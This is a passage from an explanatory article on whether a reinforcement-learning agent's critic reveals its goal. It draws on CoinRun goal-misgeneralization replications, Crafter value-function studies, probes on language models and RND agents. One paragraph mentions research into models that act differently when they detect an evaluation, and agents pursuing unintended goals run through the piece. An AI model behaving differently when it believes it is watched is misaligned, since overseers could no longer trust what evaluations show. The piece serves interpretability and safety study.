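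A high value at the wall also doesn't necessarily mean that the wall is a goal. On the training levels, an accurate critic gives high estimates there because the coin is only a few steps away. Langosco and colleagues treat a prediction of reward as if it were a reward when they call the wall the critic's "proxy objective".

### Replications of the CoinRun result

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) reproduced the actor's side of the result in *CoinRun*. Their standard agent collected the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, compared with 55.50% for a simple policy that moved right and sometimes jumped or ducked. They suggest that the trained agent's small advantage came from avoiding monsters and lava, and they show it jumping against the right wall with the coin visible behind it. Armstrong and colleagues had a reason to emphasise the standard agent's failure, because their paper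 promotes the company Aligned AI's proprietary remedy, but their result agrees with the original. They did not examine the critic.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studied similar failures in other environments and also identified the learned goal from behaviour. In one environment, a mouse has to find cheese that is usually in a corner. The researchers scored trained policies on a second reward, never used in training, that gave 1 point for reaching the corner. Policies that scored badly on finding the cheese still scored well on reaching the corner, so they had not simply become incompetent. This method tests a proposed goal without a critic.

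*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested CoinRun agents that could ask a supervisor for help. Asking for help improved performance, but the agent's internal state was a poor early warning because methods that relied on it requested help only after mistakes had happened.

### Reading critics in 2025 and 2026

A critic can track a game's rules much better than the CoinRun critic did. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) studied a PPO agent in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. They changed one feature of a state at a time and recorded how the critic's estimate changed.

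An agent in Crafter can collect a diamond only if it has an iron pickaxe. Naderi and colleagues took 3,483 states in which the agent was about to collect one, then removed the diamond, the pickaxe or both. In 95.61% of the states, the critic's value estimate was highest when both were present. The critic had therefore learned more than a link between diamonds and reward, at least for diamonds directly in front of the agent.

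The training levels probably explain much of the difference from CoinRun. Crafter generates a new map for every episode, and agents find diamonds both with and without the right tool, so a critic that ignored the diamonds or the tool would make errors. In CoinRun's training levels, a critic could ignore the coin and still be accurate.

Crafter also provides a case where the critic's estimates matched the agent's behaviour. The agent ended 69.0% of its episodes by walking into lava. It earned 1 point for each new achievement, gained or lost 0.1 when its health rose or fell, and received no penalty for dying in lava. Late in an episode, few achievements were left and further play risked losing health. The critic's estimate was negative immediately before 71.84% of lava entries, which fits a policy that ends the episode when the expected remaining reward is negative. This evidence is weaker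 if the estimate is also often negative at other times, which is possible because it stays close to zero for most of the later part of the episode.

Naderi and colleagues tested the explanation by training another agent with a penalty of 2 points for death. It stopped walking into lava, and it collected diamonds and ate plants more often. This supports their account of the *reward*, but they trained each version with only one random seed. Editing the critic after training would not have tested the explanation, because the PPO actor does not use the critic to choose actions.

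Researchers have also found value information in networks that have no value head. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) trained a small *probe*, a simple model that reads a quantity from another network's activations. The probe predicted a language model's expected reward from that model's activations, often more accurately than a separate critic as large as the language model. Deleting a value head therefore doesn't necessarily remove all value information from a network.

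Even if that information is present, the policy may not use it. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, fitted probes to three language models that had to find a goal on a 5 × 5 grid with obstacles. They defined an action's value by the length of the shortest remaining path on the part of the map the model had seen. In 34.2% to 58.3% of states, depending on the model, the probe identified the best action but the model chose a worse one. The opposite happened in at most 1.8% of states.

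Luo and colleagues then changed the models' activations along the direction the probe used to read value, but this had little consistent effect on the models' choices. A different change, which they derived from how activations normally vary with the values of the actions, worked better. Together with the probe, it raised the smallest model's success rate on 100 test maps from 14% to 30%. The experiment shows that an observer can read accurate values from a network whose policy fails to act on them. It does not show how an RND agent works, because the values came from the researchers' own definition and the probes were not critics that had trained the models.

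If ordinary mistakes produce mismatches between a model's internal value estimates and its behaviour in a third or more of states, as they did on the grid, a mismatch alone would be a weak warning sign. This complicates the suggestion in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) that such mismatches might help identify models that act differently when they detect an evaluation.

### Designed gaps and learned gaps

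An RND policy is trained to pursue both task reward and novelty, while V_E estimates only future task reward. This gap is part of the design, so it remains even if every estimate is exact and the agent is playing the game it trained on. Adding the novelty head's estimate to V_E with the right weight closes the gap.

The gap between actor and critic in CoinRun came from learning. There was only one reward, so the critic was not missing a reward component. Both fitted the training levels well but diverged in a situation those levels did not include. More varied training might close such a gap, but reweighting the critic would not.

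An RND agent can have both kinds of gap at once. If it leaves a route to a key for an unfamiliar corridor, V_E may fall only because the actor was also trained on novelty. An observer can check this by comparing the action with the combined advantage, 2A_E + A_I. If the total is higher for the corridor, the design explains the choice. If it is higher for the key, the cause may be a learned gap, incomplete training or an error in the estimates. Repeating the comparison on familiar and altered levels would help distinguish these causes.

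### Do two-head agents show that a critic is not a goal?

RND seems to give an unusually clear argument that a critic is not a goal. In the earlier corridor example, A_E was −0.3 and A_I was +0.8, so the two rewards favoured opposite actions. Both value heads could be perfectly accurate, but the actor could not follow both advantages, so accuracy cannot make a critic the agent's goal.

If the designer changed the score's coefficient from 2 to −2, the agent would learn to avoid points. Its V_E would still train on the same reward by the same rule, and it could predict the agent's low score just as accurately. So neither the definition nor the accuracy of V_E would show whether an agent seeks or avoids points.

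The obvious reply is that each value head covers only part of the objective, so neither should be expected to match the whole. The actor trains on 2A_E + A_I, which is +0.2 in the corridor, so the correctly weighted sum favours the action that training reinforces. If the score's coefficient is set to −2, the sum and the training objective change in the same way. On this view, RND shows only that a single value head does not capture the policy's goal.

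The reply is right about the designed gap, and the argument from RND cannot show that a complete critic must differ from the policy's goal. But the weights used to sum the two value heads have to come from the training code or from a study of the actor's behaviour. RND also discounts the two rewards at different rates, so the sum is not the value of a single mixed reward with one discount factor. This is why the agent's preferences can reverse as rewards get closer.

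Even a correctly weighted critic does not show that a policy pursues the training objective. The critic estimates how much of the objective the policy will obtain, and every policy has such a value, including one that presses buttons at random. To show pursuit, an observer has to check that the policy prefers actions with higher combined advantages. CoinRun's critic needed no weights because it estimated the whole training reward. The actor still moved away from the states with the highest estimates once the wall was permeable.

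Agent57 is the best case for the reply, because the weighted sum Q_E + βQ_I directly determines its actions. Apart from random moves, the agent cannot pass through a permeable wall while the sum is higher for staying. If its value estimates extrapolated badly to a new level, it would still act on them. An observer could then predict its next action from the sum, even if the estimates no longer had much to do with the rewards it had trained on.
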